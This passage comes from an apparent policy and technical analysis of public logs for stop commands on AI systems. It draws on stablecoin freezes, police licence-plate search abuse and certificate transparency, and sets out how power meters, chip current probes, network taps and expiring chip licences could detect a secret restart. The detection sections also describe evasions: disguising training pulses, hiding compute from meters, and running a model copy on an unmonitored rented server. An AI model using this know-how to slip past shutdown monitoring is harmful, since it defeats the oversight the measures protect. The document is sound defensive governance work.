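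In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected records of freezes of two stablecoins, USDT and USDC, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. Between November 2017 and August 2025, the companies behind them froze 2,759 addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. Wu and colleagues excluded 454 where the company later lifted the freeze or was recovering lost tokens, and 192 that were shared services or had never held the token. They then looked for a public explanation for the other 2,113.

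| Public explanation | Addresses |
|---|---|
| On the US sanctions list | 41 |
| Found in court records | 139 |
| Transfers resembled a phishing scheme | 461 |
| None found | 1,472 |

For about 70% of these addresses, outsiders can see that the company froze the money but not why. Many of the freezes may have been proper, for example at the request of police who wanted to keep an investigation secret, but outsiders can't tell them apart from abuses. A stop log that recorded commands without reasons would have the same problem.

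Some targets escaped, as at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were empty by the time the freeze took effect. With USDT, the first signature on a freeze is public before the remaining signers have approved it, which can warn the target. This is another argument for letting a stop command take effect before its entry appears in the log.

One disputed freeze shows that exposure may achieve little by itself. In September 2025 the investor Justin Sun moved about $9 million worth of tokens issued by World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. The company appeared to respond by freezing Sun's wallet, which Fortune (2025) reported a day later from blockchain data. More than seven months afterwards, Sun sued to have the tokens released. The Block's *Justin Sun sues World Liberty Financial over WLFI token freeze, governance exclusion*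 (2026) reports that Sun alleges the freeze followed criticism of one of the company's proposals, and that the company calls the suit meritless. A court still has to decide whether the publicly visible freeze was an abuse.

Nobody appears to have counted how often owners misuse a pause or a freeze. In *JANUS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat a pause that only the owner can trigger as a risk to users. They built a tool that finds such powers in a program's code, but finding one does not show that anyone has abused it.

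The evidence on outright fraud is better. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (Huynh, Dau and colleagues, 2023) identified 11,943 "trapdoor" tokens on the exchange Uniswap. People could buy these tokens but not sell them at a profit, because the creator had hidden a bug or an owner-only control in the code. Buyers used about 267,000 addresses and lost about a billion dollars.

The code and every transaction were public. The tool that found the tokens works only on readable source code, so anyone with enough skill could have found the traps first. The creators went ahead anyway, probably because a blockchain address does not identify its owner. People could expose a trap without learning who had set it, so p stayed close to zero. A stop log can avoid this problem by tying every key to a named person or office.

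### Police searches of licence-plate records

The police are easier to identify. The company Flock Safety runs cameras that photograph the plates of passing cars, and officers can search the photos to see where a car has been. It has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network*. The system logs the officer's name, the time, the plate and a reason for each search. Residents and researchers have obtained many of these logs through public records requests, and the website Have I Been Flocked lets anyone search them.

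The logs have exposed a great deal of misuse. The cases below come from IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed* and two lists kept by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm: *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) and *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Some of the allegations have not reached a verdict.

| Place | Alleged misuse | How it came to light |
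|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 searches in two months for a woman the officer was dating and her former partner | One of the two looked up their own plate on Have I Been Flocked |
| Indian River County, Florida | Hundreds of searches for a partner | A reporter noticed odd patterns in public logs |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands of searches for a former fiancée over several years | A reporter asked the sheriff's office |
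| Habersham County, Georgia | Tracking a partner | Internal audit |

In another case, a Georgia police chief looked up a woman and her teenage daughter about 600 times, a figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took from Have I Been Flocked.

Estimates of how often police have misused Flock license plate readers vary with the definition of misuse. By early September 2026, the Institute for Justice had listed 197 incidents, including some in which a camera error led police to stop an innocent driver. Later that month, Tech Times' *Flock AI Scandal Explodes as Five More Cops Face Criminal Charges* (2026) put the number of documented violations above 244. According to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026), the Washington Post counted at least 100 police employees who had been charged or accused. *Five Indianapolis police officers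 accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) quotes the city's police chief as saying that the five officers' conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory.

None of these figures shows whether abuse has become rarer. Known cases have increased quickly, but this could be because officers are misusing the system more or because more people are reading the logs. Auditing a random sample of searches every year by the same method would help distinguish the two, but nobody appears to have published a series of such audits.

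The individual cases suggest the logs deterred few of these officers. They must have known the system recorded their searches, since it prompted them for a reason each time. A Milwaukee detective now facing charges had been investigating a colleague only months earlier, according to Straight Arrow News' *Another police officer has been charged for abusing Flock surveillance technology*. An officer who lost his job and received probation told the Washington Post that nearly everyone in his department misused the computer system, and that "they don't audit it [nearly] as much as they should."

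The penalties were serious. Departments have fired many officers, and a prosecution in Lufkin, Texas, involves 100 felony counts. But for years the probability of being caught, p, was low because hardly anyone looked at the logs. It may be higher now that victims and reporters look at them. If so, abuse should fall over the next few years, which would be the best evidence yet that a public log deters abuse.

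The volume of entries makes these logs hard to check. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers made 230,000 searches in two years and entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of them. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Wisconsin Examiner describes a nationwide audit of 11.4 million searches in which the reason was only "investigation" for about 14.5% and only dots for 22,743. The officer in Milwaukee had also typed "investigation" all 179 times.

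Flock tried to block improper reasons with software, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group, says officers found that the software accepted "hehehe". Flock then switched to a menu of acceptable reasons, but an officer can still choose a false one. A stop log would have so few entries that a reader could question every vague reason.

### Hesitation over justified stops

A public record might also deter officials from stopping an AI system when they should. An official who fears press criticism for a needless halt may wait too long to order a necessary one. If the system is dangerous, that delay could do more harm than the abuses the log prevents.

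The risk follows from the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose an official thinks a system has a 70% chance of being dangerous and a 30% chance of being harmless. The official expects 10 points of blame for either a needless stop or a disaster that a stop would have prevented, but only if the public finds out.

| What the public can see | Expected blame for stopping | Expected blame for doing nothing |
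|---|---|---|
| No log, and a 20% chance that either mistake comes out | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A log of stop commands | 3 | 1.4 |
| A log of stop commands and of warnings received | 3 | 7 |

Without a log, an official deciding whether to stop an AI system is better off ordering the stop. A log of stop commands makes every needless stop visible but leaves inaction as hard to trace as before, so the official is then better off doing nothing. If the log also includes the warnings the official received, ignoring a warning becomes riskier than ordering a stop. Whoever gives the warning would have to submit it to the log, since the official might leave it out.

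No study appears to have tested directly whether publication makes people hesitate to stop a system. The nearest evidence again comes from blockchains, where everyone can see a pause. Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 thefts and other failures between 2016 and 2026 in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. A pause, a freeze or a similar measure could in theory have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used such a measure in 130 of those 601 (22%).

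*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) examined 183 attacked programs. Of the 87 that had a pause command, 51 were paused within 48 hours of the attack, but only one within the first hour.

Other explanations for these figures are at least as likely as reluctance. The 2022 study suggests that owners did not yet have systems that could spot an attack in time. Many of the programs in Elem and Talmon's data may have had no pause command, and some attacks take only one transaction.

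Owners also intervened far more often when more money was at stake. The 130 cases where somebody intervened account for about $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion in losses. The average loss was $58 million in those cases, compared with $4.4 million where nobody intervened. People may overcome their hesitation when a threat is serious, or the largest programs may have better tools.

Some responses were very fast even though they were public. In the 52 cases for which Elem and Talmon found reliable timings, the median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes where a small group of key holders could act. Appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that needed a vote took days or weeks.

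They also used software to rate the tone of 271 online posts about such interventions, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (favourable). The ten sets of posts averaged 0.03. Reactions to particular incidents ranged from −0.20 to 0.21, and general discussion of emergency pauses scored −0.13. Rating posts by their vocabulary is a crude method, but the results don't suggest that people who pause a system should usually expect strong public hostility.

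This evidence applies only partly to AI. The owners of a blockchain program are often protecting their own business, whereas a regulator who halts a company's AI system imposes the cost on the company. The regulator therefore has less to lose by waiting.

Published criteria and legal protection can make a justified stop easier to order. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing the criteria for intervention before any incident. An official could then defend a stop by pointing to the criterion that applied, even if the alarm turned out to be false. They also mention an agreement that gives legal protection to people who help in good faith during an attack on a blockchain program. A law on AI stops could protect officials in the same way, while leaving them liable for stops ordered for private gain.

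Shorter stops would also help. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a pause that ends automatically at a deadline and cannot be repeated for some time afterwards. Any trustee could then call an emergency pause, but no one could keep the program paused indefinitely. This would reduce the harm a mistaken pause does and what someone could gain from an abusive one.

An AI system should not restart automatically, because the danger may still be there. Instead, the stop authority could be required to sign a renewal by the deadline, giving fresh reasons. If it didn't, an independent body could review the case and sign the resume command.

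### Abuse that moves out of the record

People can also respond to a public record by putting less in it. After the police logs became public, an intelligence centre near Houston told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for a search, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. 404 Media later reported that the FBI and the Department of Justice were sharing the warning too.

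On 11 December 2025, Flock removed licence plates and officers' names from the logs that police departments share across its network, so a victim could no longer find their own plate there. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an explanation that the change protects officers and active investigations.

Some people avoid being logged by getting someone else to act for them. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy ran 10 unauthorised searches for a colleague who had no access to the system, so the log would have shown the deputy's name instead of the colleague's. Some authorities avoid creating a record. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* reports that Indian states often issue no formal order when they shut down the internet. The US government delayed GPT-5.6 with a request rather than an order.

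The operator of a stop log couldn't secretly remove names from old entries, but could still leave a field out of new ones. The enforcement point should therefore reject any resume command that lacks the signer's name or a reason. A change to the required fields could go through the same public waiting period as a new key.

Informal pressure to restart a system is easier to expose than informal pressure to stop one. If an independent party runs the enforcement point, the agents stay off until a named person signs a public resume command. An executive can privately pressure the head of security to sign, but the head of security has a good reason to refuse because their name will be on the log entry. If a second signature from another organisation were also required, the executive would have to find two people willing to sign.

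An official's request that a company stop or delay a system needs no signature, because the company can comply by itself. A law that required officials to log these requests could also require companies to log the ones they receive, and could protect companies from retaliation if they refuse. A company that depends on government contracts or export licences might still comply quietly.

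## Detecting a restart by measuring the machines

A company that restarts its agents without a command leaves no entry in the log, but outsiders can still measure the power its machines draw, the heat they give off and the data they exchange. Detecting a restart this way is fairly easy if every chip at a site should be off, but much harder if the stopped system shares its machines with other systems that are allowed to keep running.

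### When every chip should be off

A shutdown is easy to verify if the operator unplugs the whole data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of how countries could check each other's compliance, inspectors can confirm this from the power draw, provided they also know about any generators or batteries on the site. Thermal imaging might work too. If only the AI chips have to be off, cameras or visits can show that nobody has plugged them back in. One of the survey's examples is a site where all the AI chips are stacked on a table instead of in server racks.

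Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take less than a year to set up a way to unplug a data centre and verify that it is unplugged. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, for which they assume political support like that in the United States after the 9/11 attacks, but this method needs no new technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise see no technical obstacle to periodic inspections or continuous monitoring of data centres.

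Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts. Suppose the three hundred agents and the model behind them run on four such servers in the company's own building, and the company cuts power to the servers on Monday night. A meter on the cable that feeds them should then read zero. If somebody restarts the servers on Wednesday and they are busy, the meter will read about 40 kilowatts. Detecting the restart does not require knowing what the servers are computing, and one reading a minute would be enough.

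A meter and a camera could also cover the months after the single audit that the AI Kill Switch Act provides for.

Powering chips off also stops them from doing useful work. For that reason, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats powering chips off in front of inspectors as a last resort. The method suits an AI system with its own machines better than one that shares them.

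### Power readings at a working site

At a busy site with a 10-megawatt load, one restarted server would add 0.1%. Ordinary changes in demand would hide it.

Better meters would not solve this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter while also doing permitted work. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A given amount of energy can therefore correspond to very different amounts of work. If energy were the only limit, the largest amount of hidden work that the readings could not exclude would be:

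β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

Here C is the most work the machine could do in the period in its declared number format, h is the fraction of C that the declared work uses, and β is the hidden work as a fraction of C. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation, and ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used for idling, cooling and the like. The machine time that the declared work leaves free sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies.

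Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16, meaning the meter could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed that capacity by using a faster number format. With the tightest extra restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work for comparison, β fell to 0.059.

A complete stop sets h to zero, so the first term disappears. Cutting the power to the chips also removes much of the second. Outsiders can therefore check a full shutdown with a simple meter, but they learn little from it about a partial shutdown.

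### Training has a pulse

A meter may still reveal what kind of work a site is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this for training. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. This gives the whole site's power draw a regular pulse. The pulse speeds up and slows down as the hardware heats up or one chip lags, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector follows it instead:

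1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 pulses a second is compared with the rest.
3. It finds the path from piece to piece that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump.
4. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

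Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated some. They took the model of training power from earlier work based on published measurements. They built the model of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) themselves and have not checked it against real readings. In 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the detector found 96% to 100% of the training runs, depending on how much the pulse wandered.

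The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be useless for this purpose.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period produces about three false alarms per site per day. The day-long version of the test combines the evidence from successive periods and raises an alarm only when the total is strong enough, which may be well before the day ends. Its target false-alarm rate is 0.1% for the whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

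An operator can lower these rates by disguising training, especially when the measurements cover only five minutes. With a day of measurements, the test still detected 87% of the best-disguised runs. In a small-scale trial, that disguise required 93% more computation to train a model equally well.

The larger problem for a stop log is that restarting a deployed model is inference, not training. Kimpson and colleagues treated inference as innocent in their simulations and set the detector's threshold to ignore it, so the company could restart all three hundred agents without setting it off. The detector would be more useful for a stop that covers training, such as Anthropic's freeze of some training environments in April. Even then, some permitted work has a pulse similar to that of training, including bulk jobs in which a model processes many documents in step.

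### Probes on individual chips

Inference is easier to recognise close to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

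*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method closer to what a stop log needs. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. For a stopped system whose chips still have power, the declared work would be "idle".

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current on one H200 GPU. The declared work was idling and two phases of inference, reading prompts and generating text. A monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive readings looked abnormal. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

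Kimpson did not test a monitor trained only on idling. The reverse case is encouraging, because a monitor trained only on text generation was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But idle current varied more than one might expect. The full monitor flagged 9% of the idle readings from one day and only 0.1% from the day before.

A monitor may also accept forbidden work as normal and raise no alarm if someone made the initial recordings carelessly or dishonestly. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run work that should set off the alarm. With a stop log, inspectors could run this check during the monthly test by starting the model for a minute before the resume command and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

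### Network traffic

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys six largely independent ways to check how an operator uses its chips. One is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.

Training across thousands of chips produces a lot of this traffic, but inference does not. According to Scher and Thiergart, dozens of closely linked chips, or at most a few hundred, can run a model efficiently, and these groups need to exchange little more than text. If each of the three hundred agents produced 50 word fragments a second at four bytes each, their combined output would be 60 kilobytes a second, less than a typical video call.

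Even that much would be suspicious at a site that should be silent, but at a busy site inspectors would have to analyse the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest kinds of tap need redesigned hardware beside the chips.

### Signed chip reports and expiring licences

Chips already measure their own power, temperature and activity. But the operator's software reads these measurements, so the operator can invent them or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. A chip with its own protected key could sign each report along with a fresh random number from the monitor, which would prevent replays. Baker and colleagues expect such features to give the most detailed view of how an operator uses its chips, but warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that the inspecting side can't trust.

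A chip without power can't sign reports, so when a system should be off, missing reports could mean that it has stopped or that someone has blocked its connection. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, mounted next to the AI chip, that could count the chip's total operations. Inspectors could read the count after the stop and again before the restart. Any increase would show that somebody had used the chip, but inspectors would find out only at the second reading.

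Under a system of expiring licences, a chip runs only while it holds a licence signed by a regulator and valid for a fixed time or amount of computation. The renewal can arrive on a portable drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If the regulator refused to renew licences while the log contained a stop command that nobody had lifted, a secretly restarted system would soon halt, even if nobody noticed the restart.

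Whether Wednesday's restart works depends on the length of the licence. If the company's chips received a seven-day licence every Sunday at noon, they would still have nearly six days left after Monday's stop, and the restart would work. If they received a one-day licence every day at noon, the last one would run out on Tuesday and the restart would fail. With one-day licences, however, an outage at the regulator lasting more than a day would halt every licensed chip, including those running a hospital's systems.

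The surveys differ on how close such licences are. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that firmware updates could add them to existing chips within one to three years, though the licences would be very unlikely to withstand a government determined to break them. A year later, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based monitoring and restrictions their lowest rating, for technologies without a working prototype. Barnett wrote in 2026 that early work on chip monitoring existed but had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

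The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it requires | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Chips that someone has moved, added or plugged in | Access to the site | Under 1 year for unplugged chips |
| Site power meter | Power use at a site that should be off | A meter the operator can't alter | Under 1 year |
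| Sensors on chips or servers | Training, inference or idling | Mass production, since there are millions of chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Secure processor beside the chip | The work done, or a count of operations | New tamper-proof hardware | 2 to 5 years |
| Expiring licence | Nothing, but it halts the chip | Secure firmware, with cameras to detect tampering | 1 to 3 years |

Baker and colleagues also include whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. Someone who restarts a stopped system at night usually has coworkers who will find out, but it is uncertain how many would report it.

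### Comparing the measurements with the log

A meter alone can't distinguish a proper restart from a secret one, but a comparison with the log can.

| | Log shows a stop in force | Log shows a resume command |
|---|---|---|
| Machines quiet | Consistent | Permitted to run, but not yet running |
| Machines active | Alarm | Consistent |

Detecting a restart from meter readings requires the log entry for the stop to list the machines it covers and their meters. The log also needs an entry type for maintenance. Otherwise, a technician who turns on a server to replace a fan will set off the alarm.

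Suppose the four servers start drawing 40 kilowatts at 02:10 on Wednesday. At 02:15 the monitor's software finds no resume command for Monday's stop and alerts the regulator's duty officer. The company can't reply that the entry is on its way, because a resume command has to be public before it takes effect.

The alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Kimpson compares this kind of alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which may have an innocent cause but which inspectors look into to find out what happened. This works only if false alarms are rare enough for inspectors to follow up.

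The number of false alarms would depend on the error rate and the number of sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, not all of them used for AI. Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for detecting inference at a stopped site, so the calculation below uses the rates from the simulated training test and assumes that the day-long test starts afresh each day.

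- Five-minute test: 500 sites × 365 days × 288 periods × 1% = 525,600 false alarms a year
- Day-long test: 500 sites × 365 days × 0.1% = about 183 false alarms a year

The log reduces both figures, because activity is suspicious only while a stop is in force. If each site were under a stop for five days a year, the sums would be:

| When the monitor checks | Site-days a year | False alarms, five-minute test | False alarms, day-long test |
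|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 182,500 | 525,600 | 183 |
| Only during a stop | 2,500 | 7,200 | 2.5 |

Inspectors could easily follow up two or three false alarms a year, but not 7,200. The true number could be higher than two or three, because three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days are compatible with a rate of up to 0.44%, which would produce 11 a year during stops. A real site may also have a fault that causes repeated false alarms.

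Suppose that each site has one five-day stop a year, and that five of the 500 stops are broken by a secret restart. A day-long test that caught 90% of these would produce 4.5 genuine alarms a year and 2.5 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. Even if the five-minute test caught all five, only about one in 1,400 of its alarms would be genuine. Without the log, inspectors could not quickly separate the five secret restarts from the 495 proper ones.

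Probes on individual chips would need similar care. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling, which is enough for only a very rough estimate of the rate. At that rate, the company's 32 chips would produce about 225 false alarms between Monday night and Thursday morning. Requiring simultaneous alarms from several chips in one server would filter out most of these, if the errors are independent. For servers that should have no power at all, the plain meter on the cable would be cheaper and more reliable.

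### Restarts that the meters miss

These methods all work only on chips that somebody monitors. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The company could leave its four metered servers switched off and run a copy of the model on a rented server in another country. The power readings would then match the log even though the model was running.

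Ordering the company to delete its copies would not be enough, because training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, as well as versions saved along the way, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Searching for unmonitored sites is also unpromising when the copy needs so few chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead. Tracking would not help with chips that smugglers or earlier buyers have already dispersed.

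Measurements also can't yet identify which model is running. If a data centre had served both Fable 5 and other models in June 2026, its chips could have kept answering requests throughout the suspension, and a probe that recognised inference would have detected nothing unusual. Kimpson used one small model on one chip and did not test whether the monitor could tell models apart.

Many companies that use AI agents don't own the chips. If the three hundred agents called a model over the internet, their work would be spread across a provider's machines and mixed with that of thousands of other customers. The provider's record of requests from the company's account would then be much better evidence of a restart than any meter, but the provider would have to agree to disclose it.

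## What publication reveals and how to limit it

Attackers and competitors can read a public stop log as easily as a regulator can. Researchers have put certificates for decoy websites in certificate logs and timed the first visitors, and the results give a good idea of how quickly attackers and competitors would read a stop log.

### Decoy names in certificate logs

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes an April 2018 experiment with 11 web addresses that had random 12-character names. Nobody could have guessed the names, which became public only when their certificates were logged. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the log entry. For nine of the 11, someone connected to the website within about two hours. Most visitors did little, but one machine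 tried 30 ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), probably looking for a way in.

Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis ran a much larger experiment in *Uninvited Guests*. Over ten weeks from November 2021, they logged 4,657 certificates for decoys. Each decoy's name had a random part that nobody could guess and a word chosen to attract a certain kind of visitor. The decoys received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. The first visitor arrived after 5.9 minutes on average, and in some cases after 12 seconds.

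| Kind of name | Example | Visitors who sent a single request | Visitors on a public blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous brand | paypal-reviews | Almost 80% | 5.1% |
| Software that attackers look for | wp-admin | About 30% | 6.6% |
| Harmless word | blue | About 30% | 7.7% |

Many visitors to the brand names were probably security companies checking for phishing sites, which would explain why most of them looked once and left. Others tried to log in or requested files that often contain passwords or source code. Kondracki and colleagues grouped related visitors and found 105 malicious campaigns. Machines that scan the internet by numerical address also contacted the servers, but they shared fewer than 2% of their addresses with the visitors who used the names, so publication had brought the decoys mostly new visitors.

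Later reports describe similar results. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) summarises a study in which decoy sites ran for 200 days and received probes within seconds of publication. In August 2023 a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, got a certificate for a new site and saw a scanner arrive almost at once.

A stop log would help attackers less than a certificate log does, because a certificate entry contains an address they can visit, while a stop entry describes a system that is off. The greater danger is to similar systems that are still running. If the company stopped its three hundred agents because of a flaw in their underlying model, every other customer of that model may have the same flaw. An attacker's software could read the entry within minutes, before most of those customers had asked anyone to look at it.

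Entries can also reveal things about people who aren't in the log. Scheitle and colleagues took common words from logged domain names, combined them with other domains and tested the 210.7 million resulting names. They found 18.8 million new names that existed, only 1.1 million of which were on a large public list. Similarly, if nine customers of one AI supplier logged a stop on the same evening, a reader could reasonably guess that a tenth customer, who isn't in the log, had stopped too.

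### Why certificate logs still show full names

Internet engineers tried for years to let companies hide part of a domain name, which they called redaction. Messeri's *trans*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, lists the designs they considered. The table shows how each design would treat "top.secret.example.com".

| Design | What the log would show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | ?.?.example.com | The domain's owner can't tell which name the certificate is for |
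| Hashes | Hashes of "top" and "secret", then example.com | Anyone can hash likely words and compare |
| Hashes with a public random number | The same, but different for each certificate | Guessing still works, one certificate at a time |
| Hashes with a random number kept in the final certificate | The same, without the random number | Anyone who finds the certificate can reveal the name |

Messeri reported no agreement on which of these anyone could implement, and said that certificate authorities and browser makers were both unhappy.

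Google had to decide how much redaction Chrome would accept. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, ruled out unlimited redaction, since an entry that hid everything except ".com" would not help anyone find a bad certificate. One compromise would have let companies hide names only within a part of their domain they had set aside, so the log would show "?.secret.example.com". Two months later, Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, announced that Chrome was unlikely to accept redacted certificates until somebody answered the objections to them.

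Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, but Symantec still let customers redact site names. It put the redacted entries in a separate log called Deneb. In *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, Ayer reports that visitors to one of Chase's websites got an error page when Chrome began to enforce the order. The site was public, so there had been no reason to hide its name. Ayer also found redacted certificates for apparently public sites at Amazon, FedEx, Goldman Sachs and Siemens.

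The IETF's working group removed redaction from the next version of the standard. A separate draft, *Certificate Transparency: Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017), expired that July and never became a standard. Companies that want to hide a name now use a private certificate or a wildcard certificate, which covers every name of the form "*.example.com".

Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* collects arguments for and against redaction, and several of them apply to stop logs. Hiding names does not change the number of entries, so a manufacturer that gets a certificate for every device still reveals how many it has made. Companies may hide everything by default, as the Chase case suggests. A domain owner who sees an unfamiliar redacted entry needs someone to reveal the hidden part, and if applicants can refuse, an attacker who applied for the certificate can refuse too. Nobody can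 remove a full certificate once anyone has logged it.

### What a stop entry could disclose

The name of an internal server is usually a minor secret. A stop entry could contain more damaging ones.

| What a reader could learn | Where it would appear | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an unfixed flaw | The reason for the stop | Days or weeks, until everyone affected has fixed it |
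| A thief may have a key | Refused resume commands | Days, until the company has replaced the key |
| Which customers depend on the system | Lists of affected services, or outages at the same hour | Years |
| Who can sign commands | Key changes | As long as that person has a key |
| How fast the organisation responds | The time between a warning and the stop | Until it changes its staff or procedures |

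Delaying publication helps with the first two rows but does little for the others, because a list of key holders, for example, is still just as useful to a blackmailer months later. The public log has to omit such facts permanently or give them in a less revealing form, such as an office instead of a person's name.

Hiding the contents of log entries leaves their timing and number visible. Suppose suppliers lose contact with a company's agents at 21:14 and the company logs an encrypted entry at 21:21. The suppliers will guess that the entry records a stop command. A competitor could also count the company's entries over a year and conclude that its agents are unreliable.

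Companies could disguise both with filler entries. If each of 1,000 companies added one entry an hour, real or meaningless, readers could not tell which hours included a real command. The log would grow by 8.76 million entries a year, or about 17.5 GB at 2 KB each, which still fits on a phone. A resume command might have to wait up to an hour for the next entry. Filler also cannot hide an outage that customers notice.

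### Committing now and opening later

A company can use a commitment to fix an entry's contents today and publish them later. In the formula below, m is the entry, ω is a random number and, as before, H means hashing and ‖ means joining.

1. The company writes m and picks a random ω of 256 bits.
2. It submits c = H(m ‖ ω) to the log, together with a disclosure date.
3. On that date, it publishes m and ω.
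4. Anyone can compute H(m ‖ ω) and check that the result equals c.

The company can't change the entry in the meantime, because nobody knows how to find another entry that gives the same c. The random number stops readers from working out the entry by guessing. Without it, a reader who knew the standard format might have to try 1,000 companies, ten standard reasons and the 86,400 seconds in a day. That makes 864 million combinations, which a modern graphics card can hash in about a second.

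Sealed entries work with the log-first rule for restarts. The company would send the resume command and ω privately to the enforcement point, which would compute c, check its inclusion proof and confirm that the command refers to the right stop. Public monitors would see only that the company had committed to something at a certain time. They could not recognise a thief's resume command, so someone else would have to read it.

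### Restricted access

That reader could be a regulator. The company would encrypt m and ω with the regulator's public key and attach the result to the entry. The regulator's duty officer could read the entry at once and check it against c, while everyone else waited for the disclosure date.

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could read every sealed entry, including old ones, because the log never deletes anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk in their recorder by encrypting each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the rest. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example by subpoena, can read the whole batch. The recorder also leaves the time of each event and the name of the tool readable.

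A regulator is also the wrong party to check its own stop orders. In June 2026, a log that only the Commerce Department could read would not have helped the members of Congress who were asking what the department had done. A court or a congressional committee would need access too. Without a disclosure date, restricted access can become permanent secrecy. This might happen to nonpublic information that companies submit under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill exempts it from freedom of information laws.

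### Private lookup

A supplier needs to know about the systems it deals with, not about everyone's. Some of the key transparency systems behind messaging apps let people look up a key without giving strangers a list of users, and a stop log could work in the same way:

1. The log operator has a secret key for a special function that turns a system's name into a random-looking label.
2. The log lists each entry under its label, with the contents encrypted.
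3. A supplier sends the operator the system's name and receives the label, the contents and a proof that the label belongs to that name.
4. The supplier checks the proof with the operator's public key, then finds the label in its own copy of the log.

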